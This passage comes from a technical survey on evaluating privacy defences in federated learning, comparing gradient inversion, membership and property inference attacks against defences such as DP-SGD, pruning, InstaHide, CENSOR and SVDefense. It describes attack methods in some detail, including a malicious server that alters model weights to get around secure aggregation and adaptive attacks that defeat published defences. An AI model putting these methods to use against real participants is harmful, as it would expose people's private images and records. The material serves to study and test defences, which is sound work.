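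The measured TPR depends heavily on the choice of canaries. With 500 random images, it is again about 4%. With the 500 most vulnerable real images, it is 63%, and not higher because vulnerability falls off quickly after the first few. Randomly mislabelled images come close to the worst case. A model cannot learn a rule that explains random labels, so it has to memorise each one, and memorising one does not help with the next. Five hundred images of boats on land would work less well as canaries, since the model would learn that boats can be on land.

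Canaries also have to suit the scheme. Mislabelled images reveal nothing about leakage from a training method that ignores labels, and Aerni and colleagues say there is no systematic way yet to find the best canaries for a given defence. Jälkö and colleagues say that real records may be more or less vulnerable than planted ones. A canary score therefore estimates the worst case, and it can be too low if the researchers chose poor canaries or too high if the real data contains nothing as unusual as the canaries. Aerni and colleagues used canaries to test five defences that have no formal guarantee, and found far more leakage than the standard test had suggested.

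A hospital estimating how many patients a leak might affect needs the population score. The canary score matters more to a patient with a rare disease, whose record is probably unlike most of the training data. Differential privacy limits the attack's success on every individual record, so the canary score is also the one to compare with the bound from ε.

### Which scores can share a table

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS values for two schemes are comparable if the images, pixel range, attack and averaging method are the same. For example, values measured on MNIST can't be compared with values measured on CIFAR-10, and the best of several runs in one paper can't be compared with the mean in another. Comparing identification rates also requires the same pool of candidates, and comparing label or tracing accuracies requires the same chance level or a correction for it.

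For a single image, MSE and PSNR are interchangeable, as are accuracy and advantage for a membership attack at one threshold. AUC, however, does not determine the TPR at a low FPR. On Jebreel and Sánchez's baseline CIFAR-10 model, an attack using a single threshold for all records had an AUC of 60.0%, and offline LiRA had 55.6%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the single-threshold attack identified 0.1% of members, no better than guessing, while offline LiRA identified 3.3%.

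Results for the same attack, metric and dataset can differ between papers. For undefended CIFAR-10 models, LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is 4% in Aerni and colleagues' work, 8.4% in Carlini and colleagues' and 10.3% in Jebreel and Sánchez's. Aerni and colleagues used 64 shadow models and the others used 256, and the target models also differed. A defence with a TPR of 5% could therefore look better or worse than no defence, depending on which paper's baseline a reader used. The same people need to run the same attack, with the same effort, on both the baseline and the defence.

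Reconstruction and membership scores have no common scale, so they belong in separate columns. The same scheme can have a PSNR of 9 dB and a TPR of 40%, because noise that ruins every reconstructed photograph may still leave membership easy to infer. Combining accuracy and leakage in one number, as Fan and colleagues' CAP score does, also requires first choosing a specific attack and error measure.

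## How batch size and the attacker's knowledge change the result

An attack that reconstructs one image almost perfectly from its gradient may recover nothing from the gradient of a batch of 64. Its success also depends on what the researchers let the attacker know, such as the labels of the private images. Changing the batch size or the attacker's knowledge can reverse the ranking of two defences, even when their models are equally accurate.

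### Training batch, attack batch and local steps

The training batch is the number of examples used in each step of training the model whose accuracy researchers measure. The attack batch is the number of examples behind the gradient that the attacker tries to invert. The two can differ because researchers often train a model once and compute separate gradients to attack. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained with batches of 128 but attacked gradients of 1, 16 and 32 images, so their accuracy and leakage figures describe different settings. If a participant sent single-image gradients during training, the resulting model would be different and perhaps worse.

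Taking several local steps before upload also affects how hard an update is to invert. A participant who takes 12 steps on batches of 16 sends one update that depends on 192 images. The difficulty depends on the learning rate, the factor that multiplies each gradient before it changes the parameters. With a tiny learning rate, the model barely moves between steps, so the update is almost the gradient of all 192 images at once. With a large one, each batch's gradient comes from an intermediate model that the attacker never sees, so a search for images that match one gradient uses the wrong target.

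Secure aggregation further increases the number of images combined in what the server sees. If three participants with 192 images each upload together, the server gets only a sum over 576 images. Batch size also affects how much noise DP-SGD needs for a given privacy budget, so changing it alters the defence as well as the attack.

### A larger batch hides a photograph but exposes a shared trait

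Averaging over 64 images cuts each one's share of the gradient to 1/64, and the attacker has to reconstruct all 64 together. For CIFAR-10, that means 196,608 unknown numbers instead of 3,072. But averaging doesn't shrink the effect of anything the examples have in common. Suppose a trait shifts one gradient entry by 0.1 in every record that has it, while other differences between records give that entry a standard deviation of 1. The shift is too small to detect reliably in a single record's gradient. Averaging 400 records with the trait leaves the shift at 0.1 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.05.

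Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues measured this effect for four attacks in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning* (2024). Attribute inference finds the value of an input feature, such as gender in a census record. Property inference finds a trait that is missing from the input but correlated with it. Distributional inference estimates what share of the batch has a trait, in six bands from none to nearly all. User inference identifies which of five candidates' data produced a gradient.

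For the first three attacks, the attacker had 1,000 shadow records, which are of the same kind as the private ones. The attacker computed gradients for batches of these records with known traits, and trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) to predict the trait from the gradient. For user inference, the attacker trained a small neural network that places gradients from the same person close together. The table gives the AUC of an attacker who observed several rounds, with the attack batch in brackets.

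| Data | Private trait | Attribute (16) | Property (16) | Distributional (128) | User (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, census records | Gender | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.885 | – |
| Health, medical records | Gender | 0.812 | 0.829 | 0.781 | – |
| CREMA-D, speech | Gender | – | 0.897 | 0.757 | 0.681 |
| CelebA, faces | High cheekbones | – | 0.999 | 0.952 | 0.894 |
| UTKFace, faces | Ethnicity | – | 0.917 | 0.766 | – |

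Li and colleagues found that all four attacks improved as the batch size grew. They used the census records, and the speech data for user inference. An additional reason for the improvement in distributional inference is that two neighbouring bands differ by about 25 records in a batch of 128, but by only two in a batch of 10.

The result assumes that all the records in a batch share the trait, or that a fixed proportion do. A random batch from a mixed population would reveal much less to the attacker. In federated learning, though, a phone usually belongs to one person, and a clinic may treat mostly one kind of patient. Large batches therefore don't protect a participant when all their data shares the secret trait.

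Li and colleagues left out reconstruction and membership inference, which target single records. A larger batch makes a membership attack harder if the attacker doesn't know the other records, because the target makes up a smaller part of the average gradient. Without added noise, an attacker who knows the other records can subtract their gradients at any batch size.

### Three defences at about 90% accuracy

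Huang and colleagues compared gradient pruning with two defences that change the training images instead. MixUp trains on weighted blends of k images and blends their labels in the same proportions. InstaHide also blends images, then flips the sign of randomly chosen pixel values, which makes the result look like noise to a person. The team tested the weaker of InstaHide's two versions, which blends private images only with one another.

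For each setting, a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 five times, and a subset of 50 images was attacked with Geiping and colleagues' method. The attacker knew the true labels and the batch-normalisation statistics, the means and variances used to rescale the network's internal features for each batch. The table gives the average LPIPS for three settings with almost the same accuracy. A higher score means less leakage.

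| Scheme | Test accuracy | Attack batch 1 | Attack batch 16 | Attack batch 32 | Batch 32, statistics withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.37% | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Pruning 90% of entries | 90.57% | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| MixUp, k = 6 | 90.41% | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| InstaHide, k = 4 | 90.04% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

InstaHide leaked least in every column. MixUp leaked less than pruning at an attack batch size of 1 but more at 16, so which of the two a researcher would recommend depends on the batch size tested.

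The size of that swap is uncertain. An appendix to the same paper repeats the test at batch 16 and reports 0.46 for pruning and 0.49 for MixUp, with no swap. But the MixUp scores for batch 16 and batch 32 are identical, including the best-image score and the spread, which is probably a copying error. At batch 32, pruning is ahead by only 0.03, while scores for individual images have a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.10.

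A bigger problem is that the attackers of the three schemes had different resources. An attacker can invert a pruned gradient after observing one training step. Against MixUp and InstaHide, inversion recovers only a blend, so the attacker needs a second stage to separate the original images. Huang and colleagues let that attacker observe 20 passes through the data. They also told the attacker which private images went into each blend and with what weights, which a real attacker would not know.

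That information makes the blends much easier to separate. If two private pixels a and b appear as 0.6a + 0.4b = 0.44 in one blend and 0.3a + 0.7b = 0.47 in another, the attacker solves the two equations and gets a = 0.4 and b = 0.5. InstaHide's sign flips hide whether each blended value was positive or negative, which makes the equations harder to solve.

Huang and colleagues wanted an upper limit on leakage, so their generous assumptions about the attacker are reasonable, but those assumptions make it hard to rank schemes. At batch 16, MixUp scored 0.31 and the undefended model scored 0.45, as if MixUp made training less private than using no defence. However, the attacker on the undefended model had only one step to work with, and might also have done better with 20 passes.

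The defense also changes how long the attack takes. Inverting one undefended gradient took about a quarter of an hour on a single graphics card. Under InstaHide, the attacker has to recover the whole dataset to get any one image, which Huang and colleagues estimate would take 934 hours for 5,000 images and 4.2 million hours for 500,000. They describe the first figure as more than 3,000 times the undefended time. For an attacker who wants every image, the factor is closer to 95, because inverting all 39 undefended batches would take about 10 hours.

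Pruning did worse than earlier tests had suggested. Images were still recognisable with 90% of the gradient entries removed, and Huang and colleagues estimate that stopping the attack would require removing 99.9%, which cut accuracy to 83.58%. Combining InstaHide with 90% pruning gave higher accuracy (86.10%) and a better LPIPS at batch 32 (0.73 compared with 0.63).

Huang and colleagues left out DP-SGD because they considered a fair comparison too difficult. Most of its implementations for natural images started from a pretrained model, while the other defences trained from scratch. Their reason is sound, since pretraining can account for most of a private model's accuracy, but the comparison therefore omits the only one of these defences with a proven guarantee.

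### Withholding side information

Batch-normalisation statistics help the attacker, who can use them to rescale the guessed images exactly as the network rescaled the real ones. Geiping and colleagues' code supplied these statistics along with the gradient, although participants in federated learning don't have to share them. Huang and colleagues then tested an attacker who had only running averages of these statistics over all the training data.

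An attack that used the averages in place of the batch's own statistics reconstructed the images poorly. A better attack computed the statistics from the guessed images and penalised guesses whose statistics were far from the averages. It lost some detail on 16 CIFAR-10 images and recovered nothing recognisable from a single ImageNet photograph.

As the last column of the table shows, withholding the statistics hardly changed the scores for pruning or for no defence, but it raised MixUp's score from 0.49 to 0.72, well ahead of pruning. One likely reason is that errors in the recovered blends carry over into the second stage. The accuracies are the same in both columns, so the choice between pruning and MixUp depends on whether participants share a few statistics.

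Labels are the other side information an attacker may have, and they are harder to infer when classes repeat within a batch. Huang and colleagues found that reconstructions of a batch of 16 were worse when the attacker had to recover the labels too.

Repeated labels also affect the division attack, as Eloul, Silavong and colleagues (2022) showed in *Enhancing Privacy against Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. For example, an untrained network with one fully connected layer might assign each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. If a batch contains two images from different classes, the error signal at the output for the first image's class is −0.9 for the first image and 0.1 for the second. Dividing the averaged gradients gives 1.125 times the first image minus 0.125 times the second, which is almost a clean picture of the first. With thousands of classes, the second image nearly vanishes.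 If both images belong to the same class, their error signals are equal and the attacker gets an even mixture.

Eloul and colleagues found that an attacker could invert batches of two to eight this way, without any search, if the labels were all different. They suggest filling each batch with a single class as a defence that needs no noise. That may protect individual images in a simple network, but Li and colleagues' attacks work best on such batches, because every record shares the properties that go with the class.

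### The dispute over realistic settings

*Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024) concluded that no existing attack could effectively recover private data in realistic federated learning, even without a defence. Earlier evaluations had mostly inverted a single gradient. This paper ran nine attacks on what FedAvg participants actually send, which is the change in the model after at least one full pass through their data.

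When 100 participants each trained on about 400 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 10, each upload combined about 40 training steps, and Geiping and colleagues' attack produced some vaguely recognisable images. With ten participants, who each had ten times as much data, the attack produced only blocks of colour.

Two attacks seemed to do better. GGL, which searches the images a pretrained generator can produce, gave clear pictures, which became clearer as participants used more data. Zhu, Huang and Xie suspected that the pictures came from the generator's own training data, and the attack failed when they used an untrained generator. Robbing the Fed, which inserts an extra module in front of the network to separate the images, did recover private photographs. But the module stopped a ResNet-18 from converging, while the same network reached 86% accuracy without it.

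They judged the results by eye and gave no reconstruction scores. One of their own experiments is also an exception to the conclusion. When 1,000 participants each held about 50 images and the network had a single hidden layer, an attack called DLF recovered good-quality images. The network was too simple to be useful, reaching 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the result shows how much the amount of local data matters.

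In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with a new attack called FedLeak. (They are a different group from the Fan and colleagues who published the 2020 comparison.) In FedLeak, the attacker is an honest-but-curious server with no batch-normalisation statistics or generator.

They argue that earlier attacks failed because their search methods could not solve the gradient-matching problem, not because many different images produce the same gradient. In one test, an older attack got stuck at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2. Adding visible noise to the true image changed its gradient by less than 0.1, so the attack had not come close to matching the gradient. They also point out that a ResNet-10 has 4.9 million parameters, while a batch of 128 MNIST images has about 100,000 pixels, so the gradient gives far more equations than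 there are unknowns.

FedLeak changes the search by matching only the half of the gradient entries that are largest for the current guess, and by blending the update direction at that guess with the direction a small step further on. The blending shortens steps that would overshoot. The table lists FedLeak's PSNR against a pretrained ResNet-10 when participants upload after a single training step.

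| Attack batch | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | HAM10000, skin lesions | Lung-Colon, tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23.1 | 20.1 | 23.4 | 18.4 |
| 32 | 21.3 | 19.1 | 22.5 | 17.7 |
| 64 | 19.8 | 19.0 | 22.2 | 16.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the best of three older attacks scored between 10.0 and 11.3. The scores fell slowly as the batch grew, so in these tests a batch of 64 was not much safer than one of 32.

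Local steps reduced leakage more. On the tissue slides with batches of 16, PSNR fell from 18.4 after one step to 15.6 after four and 13.6 after 12, which is about one pass through a participant's 200 images. Accuracy fell from about 90% to 85%. A uniform grey image can score 14, so we cannot tell from PSNR alone whether the attack still worked at 12 steps. Three volunteers judged that 20.4% of the reconstructions strongly overlapped in content with the originals, compared with 0.35% for ROGS, an attack that uses a generator. This is evidence of leakage, but slides of the same tissue look alike, and the volunteers did not have to pick the right slide from several of the same kind.

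Participants who held only one class leaked slightly more than those who held all five (PSNR 18.8 versus 17.7). Eloul and colleagues' argument about repeated labels would imply the reverse. A simple layer's gradient mixes same-class images evenly, but FedLeak uses the gradients of the whole network.

Both groups call their settings realistic, but each group's settings favour its own conclusion. FedLeak's participants took at most 12 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. Zhu, Huang and Xie's took about 40 or more, mostly at a rate of 0.1, which is a thousand times as high. The upload stays close to a single gradient when the steps are small, but large steps move the model far from where the attacker's calculation starts. Running FedLeak with 40 steps at the higher rate would show how much of the disagreement comes from these settings.

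The attack's success also depends on the model. FedLeak did better against wider and deeper versions of ResNet and worse against a vision transformer, where PSNR at batch size 32 was 15.6. Valadi and colleagues found that modern vision models resist inversion, but they studied different architectures, so neither result establishes how vulnerable federated learning is as a whole.

### Early training, late training and several rounds

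Many attacks work best on a network with random weights, and Zhu, Liu and Han's original search used one. Fan, Wang and colleagues compared random and pretrained weights in the first training round on the tissue slides. PSNR was 19.6 with random weights and 17.7 with pretrained ones at batch 32, and 18.3 and 16.1 at batch 64. They explain that a pretrained network responds less to new images, which gives the search less information. After several rounds of training, the difference was negligible.

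Li and colleagues also found that attacks on a single round weakened during training, because gradients shrink as the loss falls. But a server that stores every gradient can combine the evidence. In their experiments, the attacker observed the gradient of the same private batch at several stages of training and estimated the trait separately from each. If two values of the trait are equally likely at first and each round favours the right one by 70 to 30, three independent rounds raise its odds to about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%.

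On most datasets, the combined attack beat every single-round attack. But the rounds aren't fully independent, and each estimate has its own error. With only 100 shadow records, an attacker who observed ten rounds did no better than one who observed five. Li and colleagues think the small gradients near the end of training need more shadow data and the errors accumulate.

A defence tested on one gradient from late in training can look much safer than it would be in use. The DP-SGD privacy budget already accounts for an attacker who sees every round, so a fair comparison should also let the attacker see several rounds of training under the other schemes.

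### Secure aggregation and servers that change the model

Against an honest-but-curious server, secure aggregation protected data better than any change of batch size. The FedLeak attack did much worse with two participants per round and failed with three, when the summed gradients covered 576 images. In each round of Fan, Wang and colleagues' test, the cryptography took 702 seconds per participant and 794 seconds for the server, compared with 2.6 seconds for a participant's training. Li and colleagues' findings suggest that adding participants' gradients together doesn't hide a trait they all share.

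A malicious server can get around the protection altogether. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, describe an attack in which the server changes the model's weights but leaves its architecture alone, so the participants still receive the kind of network they agreed to train. It targets convolutional networks that end in fully connected layers, and works like this:

1. The server gives every output of a fully connected layer the same weights but a different threshold. Suppose two images produce the values 1.4 and 2.7, and two outputs have thresholds of 1 and 2. Both images activate the first output, but only the second image activates the second.
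2. It subtracts the second output's gradients from the first's, which leaves only the first image's contribution. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient then gives the features that entered the layer. This requires each image to have the same error signal at both outputs, which the server can arrange through the next layer's weights.
3. It works back from the features to the image. The server has already set the first convolutional layer to random weights and the later ones to pass their input through unchanged. ReLU still erases negative values, so many images could fit. The server chooses one that needs few frequency patterns to describe, a property of natural images that JPEG compression also uses.

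On a four-layer convolutional network, Gong and colleagues report a PSNR of 92.3 on CIFAR-10 at batch 32, 90.5 at batch 64 and 37.1 at batch 256. On the tissue slides, the scores were 106.6, 67.4 and 33.1. In larger batches, two images are more likely to fall between the same thresholds, where the subtraction can't separate them.

The server defeats secure aggregation by sending each participant a model in which a different small set of filters is active and the rest are zero. The participants' gradients then occupy different positions in the sum, so the server can tell them apart. With ten participants, PSNR was 53.7 for 320 images in total and 51.9 for 640.

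These scores are averages, so the batch-256 score could reflect either moderate damage to every image or near-perfect recovery of a minority. Gong and colleagues also convert an MSE of 0.25 to 54 decibels when discussing their theoretical limit. That is correct for pixel values from 0 to 255, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the same MSE would be 6 decibels.

The comparison with FedLeak wasn't made under matched conditions either. Eight of the ten scores that Gong and colleagues list for FedLeak match the original paper's to two decimal places, and the original scores came from a pretrained ResNet-10. The other two equal the scores for Robbing the Fed in the same rows, which suggests a copying error. ARES attacked a smaller network with a server that breaks the protocol, so its higher scores don't show that it is a better version of FedLeak.

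Keeping the architecture unchanged makes the attack less conspicuous, but participants who checked the weights they receive would still find a fully connected layer with identical rows and convolutional filters with a single nonzero entry each.

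## Attacks that know the defence

An honest-but-curious server can often get past a defence just by taking it into account, without tampering with the model. A static attack treats the gradient as though the participant had sent it unchanged, while an adaptive attack accounts for how the participant altered it. Many defences that stop static attacks fail against adaptive ones, so a comparison that uses only static attacks can rank schemes in the wrong order.

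### How a static attack flatters a defence

Suppose the true gradient is (0.9, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1) and the participant keeps only the largest entry, so the server receives (0.9, 0, 0, 0). A static attacker looks for an image whose full gradient is close to this. The real photograph's gradient is 0.37 away because three entries are missing. An unrelated image with gradient (0.8, 0.1, 0, 0) is only 0.14 away, so the search moves towards the wrong image. But the 0.9 still matches the real photograph exactly and doesn't match the other image, so the pruned gradient still contains evidence of which image is right.

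An adaptive attacker knows the training procedure, the defence and its settings, such as the share of entries pruned or the scale of the noise. They don't know the participant's data or the random numbers the defence drew. Cryptographers similarly assume that an attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key. Assuming this much knowledge is realistic in federated learning, where the server usually supplies the training software. Some defences are also visible in the shared gradient, for example when 99% of its entries are zero. However, knowing the scale of random noise doesn't let an attacker subtract it.

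The 2020 comparison by Fan and colleagues used a non-adaptive attack, as did many early tests of defences.

### Five defences against one inference attack

Li and colleagues tested five defences against static and adaptive attackers. Their main comparison used property inference on the Adult census dataset. A small network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from inputs that left out gender, and the attacker tried to infer the gender shared by all 16 people in a batch. The static attacker learned from undefended gradients of similar records, while the adaptive attacker learned from gradients that had gone through the same defence as the victim's.

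In this paper, advantage is the fraction of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy that the attacker closes, not TPR minus FPR. Always guessing the more common gender is right about 68% of the time, so an attacker who is right 93% of the time has an advantage of (93 − 68) / (100 − 68), or 0.78.

| Defence | What it does | Static attacker's advantage | Adaptive attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
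| None | – | 0.9363 | 0.9363 |
| Pruning | Sets the smallest 99% of entries to zero | 0 | 0.7841 |
| SignSGD | Sends only the sign of each entry | 0 | Still high |
| Adversarial perturbation | Adds small changes that fool a classifier | 0 | 1.00 |
| Information bottleneck | Adds a noisy layer that limits what the model keeps about its input | Not near 0 | Not near 0 |
| DP-SGD | Clips each gradient and adds noise | Near 0 | Near 0 |

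SignSGD had the best trade-off against the static attacker, with no advantage for the attacker and no loss of performance on the income task. Only DP-SGD gave meaningful protection against the adaptive attacker, and it made the model worse at its task.

Adversarial perturbation did more harm than good. The participant trains a classifier to guess the private trait from the gradient, then shifts each entry by up to 0.005 so that the classifier guesses wrong. But the direction of the shifts depends on the true trait, so an attacker who has seen how the defence alters gradients can infer the trait from the shifts. In this test, the attacker was right every time.

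### When a weak attacker flatters DP-SGD

DP-SGD's good result at this setting also depended on a weak attack. A gradient has too many entries for a classifier that learns from only 1,000 records, so the attacker has to shorten it first. Li and colleagues' default was max-pooling, which keeps the largest of every three neighbouring entries. They then tried principal component analysis (PCA), representing each gradient by its position along the 50 directions in which gradients vary most.

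| Noise scale σ | Stated ε per step | Shortening method | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.90 | Max-pooling | 0.30 | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 96.90 | PCA | 0.98 | 73% | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 6.46 | PCA | 0.70 | 4.7% | 0.06 |

The first two rows use the same defence and noise and differ only in the attacker's preprocessing. Max-pooling probably did badly because it tends to keep whichever entry received the most noise, while PCA combines many entries and lets their noise partly cancel. The AUC of 0.30 is a warning sign because random guessing scores 0.5, and reversing that attacker's answers would have scored 0.70.

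The ε of 96.90 is also wrong. It comes from a textbook formula, ε = Δ√(2·ln(1.25/δ))/σ, with a clipping length Δ of 2, σ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. That formula is proved only for ε below 1. Solving the exact condition for Gaussian noise gives about 284 for the same release. At σ = 1.5, the formula gives 6.46, close to the exact value of about 6.1. The two settings therefore differ by a factor of about 46 in ε, not 15.

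These figures are for a single record's noisy gradient. As Li and colleagues define the defence, every record in the batch gets its own noise, so the sum of 16 gradients has four times as much noise as a single one. The exact ε for one record in that sum is about 33 at σ = 0.1. None of these numbers directly limits property inference, because a record-level budget covers only one of the 16 people.

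### Why sending fewer bits is not enough

Li and colleagues explain their results with mutual information, which measures how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a trait has two equally likely values, the attacker starts with one bit of uncertainty. If seeing the gradient always leaves the attacker 90% sure of the value, 0.47 bits remain, so the gradient has revealed 0.53 bits.

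Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on the attacker. If a trait has m equally likely values and the gradient reveals I bits about it, the attacker is wrong at least (log₂ m − I − 1) / log₂(m − 1) of the time. With six possible values and I = 0.5, the minimum error rate is about 47%, compared with 83% for blind guessing. For a trait with two values, such as gender in these records, this simple formula gives no limit, and the full inequality has to be solved numerically.

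On this account, pruning and SignSGD fail because they reduce the number of bits the participant sends but not the information those bits carry about the trait. Thousands of plus and minus signs can easily encode one bit about gender. The information bottleneck gradually reduces what the model's internal features reveal about the input, but that doesn't guarantee that the gradient reveals less about the trait. The noise in DP-SGD does limit how much the released gradient can reveal about the true one, and therefore about anything computed from the true one.

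The limit is very loose, though. For a gradient of length 2 with noise of 0.1 on every entry, it is as much as 290 bits, while the gender of a batch is at most one bit. The theory explains why enough noise works, but it wouldn't have shown that σ = 0.1 was too little. Li and colleagues say they did not aim for tight limits. They add that mutual information describes average risk, depends on an unknown data distribution and is not simple to add up over several rounds.

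### Two attacks from 2022

Adaptive tests had exposed weak defences two years earlier. In *Learning To Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a network to reconstruct data from its gradients, using gradients of similar public data to which they had applied the defence. The table gives the mean squared error of reconstructions of single CIFAR-10 images from the gradients of a small convolutional network. A lower error means more leakage.

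| Attack | No defence | Signs only | 99% pruned | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues' matching | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.150 |
| GIAS, which uses an image generator | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.043 | 0.124 |
| Learning To Invert | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.012 |

Wu and colleagues modified the two older attacks to allow for each defence, but on the defended gradients these attacks still did no better on average than a uniform grey image, which has an error of about 0.04 on a typical photograph. GIAS did recover one of four sample images from the signs of the gradients. Learning To Invert recovered the main object in the images even from the signs alone, so an attack can allow for a defence and still be too weak to test it.

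This test added noise without clipping, so it had no finite ε. The result shows that noise of this size can be too little, but it doesn't break a differential privacy guarantee.

The attack also worked on text. On a sentence-classification task, it recovered 62% of tokens with no defence, 64% from signs, 59% after pruning and 54% with a little noise. An earlier text attack recovered between 2% and 8% in the same tests.

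The main objection to this kind of test is that the attacker needs data similar to the victim's. In the default test, the attacker had the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, while the participants held images from the separate test set. With 5,000 images the attack was nearly as good, and with 500 it still beat the older attacks on defended gradients. When the attacker had only images from other classes, the error was very high. Adding synthetic images with the same frequency patterns as photographs reduced the error to between 0.029 and 0.045 across the three defences.

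*Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GGL, the generator-based attack that Zhu, Huang and Xie later tested. The attacker estimates the defence's settings from the gradient, then accounts for them when searching for the original image. Li, Zhang and colleagues report recovering high-resolution faces and ImageNet pictures under defences that stopped all the earlier attacks they tried.

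Later tests suggest that GGL mostly measures label leakage. In *CENSOR*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave GGL gradients from six different bird photographs and got back six similar birds, none much like the originals. GGL infers the label and produces a typical example of the class. In their ImageNet tests, GGL's PSNR was 13.9 with no defence and 13.5 to 14.3 with five different defences. A grey rectangle can score 14, so those scores can't show which defence works.

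### Two recent defences and their own adaptive tests

CENSOR, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, replaces each layer's gradient with a random vector that is perpendicular to it and has the same length. The participant makes 20 such candidates and sends the one that reduces the loss most. Zhang and colleagues use the defence in the first few epochs because they found that most attacks succeed only early in training. They report about 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without it.

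The adaptive attacker in the CENSOR paper repeats the defence many times and averages the results to cancel the randomness. This made almost no difference. On ImageNet, it raised PSNR from 13.3 to 13.4. But averaging is a poor test of CENSOR, because it works when random changes are centred on the true gradient, and CENSOR removes the true gradient's direction from every candidate. The test also doesn't cover a gap in the published pseudocode, in which a participant sends the true gradient if none of the 20 candidates lowers the loss.

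Luo, Yau and Song (2025), in *SVDefense*, used a simpler attack. They ran CENSOR for only the first five epochs, following its own setup, and attacked later epochs. They also tailored attacks to four other defences. The table shows PSNR on MNIST digits, where higher values mean more leakage.

| Defence | What it does | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CENSOR | Sends a random direction perpendicular to the gradient | 8.2 | 16.4 |
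| PRECODE | Adds a layer with random values to the model | 3.6 | 57.4 |
| Pruning | Removes the smallest 90% of entries | 12.9 | 36.1 |
| Soteria | Removes 80% of the entries in fully connected layers | 10.8 | 38.7 |
| Dual gradient pruning | Removes the smallest 75% and the largest 5% | 9.7 | 35.6 |

The static attack did no better against any of the five than a black image, which scores about 13 on a thin MNIST digit. The adaptive attacks recovered nearly perfect digits from all except CENSOR. Keeping CENSOR on throughout training would close the gap that Luo and colleagues used, but they found that this reduced final accuracy by 8% to 18% on their four tasks. Any comparison with another scheme therefore has to measure CENSOR's accuracy and protection under the same schedule.

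Luo and colleagues' defence breaks each layer's update into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest, and drops the weaker ones. Participants with unevenly distributed classes drop more, because their data is easier to reconstruct. On a speech-command task, the defence reached 79.9% accuracy, compared with 78.0% with no defence and 53.5% with Gaussian noise at a scale of 0.03.

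Luo and colleagues tested SVDefense and the noise methods against only the standard matching attack in their main leakage comparison. They argue that dropping patterns changes every entry irreversibly, so an adaptive attacker has nothing to undo. They also prove that averaging over simulated noise makes an attack on noisy gradients worse. But that proof covers only one kind of adaptation, and their own results show that another kind works. On CIFAR-10, the matching attack scored 12.8 dB against Gaussian noise at 0.03, while an attack based on Learning To Invert scored 15.9 dB against noise more than three times as large.

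That learned attack was also the only one they tailored to SVDefense, which had the lowest leakage of the five schemes in the test.

| Scheme | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| SVDefense | 14.3 | 0.15 |
| Laplace noise, scale 0.1 | 15.6 | 0.24 |
| Gaussian noise, scale 0.1 | 15.9 | 0.25 |
| Outpost, adaptive noise and pruning | 17.1 | 0.34 |
| pFGD, which removes low frequencies | 17.6 | 0.37 |

The noise was 0.1 in this test but 0.03 in the accuracy test. The higher noise helps the noise methods on leakage, but SVDefense still did better. Luo and colleagues consider the attack unrealistically strong, because an attacker who already has similar data would have little reason to invert gradients. This underrates the threat, because an attacker with a collection of public chest X-rays may still want a particular patient's X-ray, which the collection doesn't contain.

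The attack may have been too weak, since it learned only from the truncated gradients. SVDefense also uploads the exact length of each row of the original gradient and a number for each layer that tracks how unevenly the participant's classes are distributed. A full test would give the attacker everything the server receives.

### Showing that an attack is strong enough

Every comparison needs a row for the undefended model, because an attack that fails there can't be used to test a defence. The same row can show that an attack is undertuned. An attacker who has the true gradient could prune, round, clip or add noise to it themselves, so the defended gradient can't reveal more than the original. If the attack scores better with the defence on, its undefended score is too low.

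In one of Wu and colleagues' language-model tests, the older text attack recovered 74% of tokens from the full gradient and 100% from its signs. They checked the result and concluded that comparing signs was a better way to run the search. The full gradient already leaked every token, so the 26-point difference does not mean that SignSGD increased leakage. Adversarial perturbation, however, can increase leakage, because the participant also uses the private trait to choose the changes.

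An attack also needs as much tuning for each defence as for the baseline. Li and colleagues chose their random forest after comparing five kinds of attack model on single records. Combined with max-pooling, it worked well on undefended gradients but failed against noise, which made DP-SGD look safe until they tried PCA. For every scheme, the attacker should have the same amount of similar data and computing time, and should try the same number of settings. Researchers who propose a defence have the least reason to try hard to break it, so their reports should list every attack they tried, including the ones that failed. For membership inference, Aerni and colleagues adapted their attack to each defence they tested.

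Even a well-tuned attack may work better against one defence than another, so a comparison should run several attacks and rank each scheme by the one that works best against it. Zhang and colleagues' data show how much this matters. They attacked the gradients that an untrained ResNet-18 produced for single ImageNet photographs, kept the best of four runs and averaged over ten images. The table gives PSNR for all five of their attacks except GGL.

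| Defence | Geiping and colleagues' matching | GradInversion | GIAS | GIFD | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 17.9 | 18.5 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 16.3 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Clipping | 18.9 | 14.8 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Pruning | 19.4 | 18.8 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
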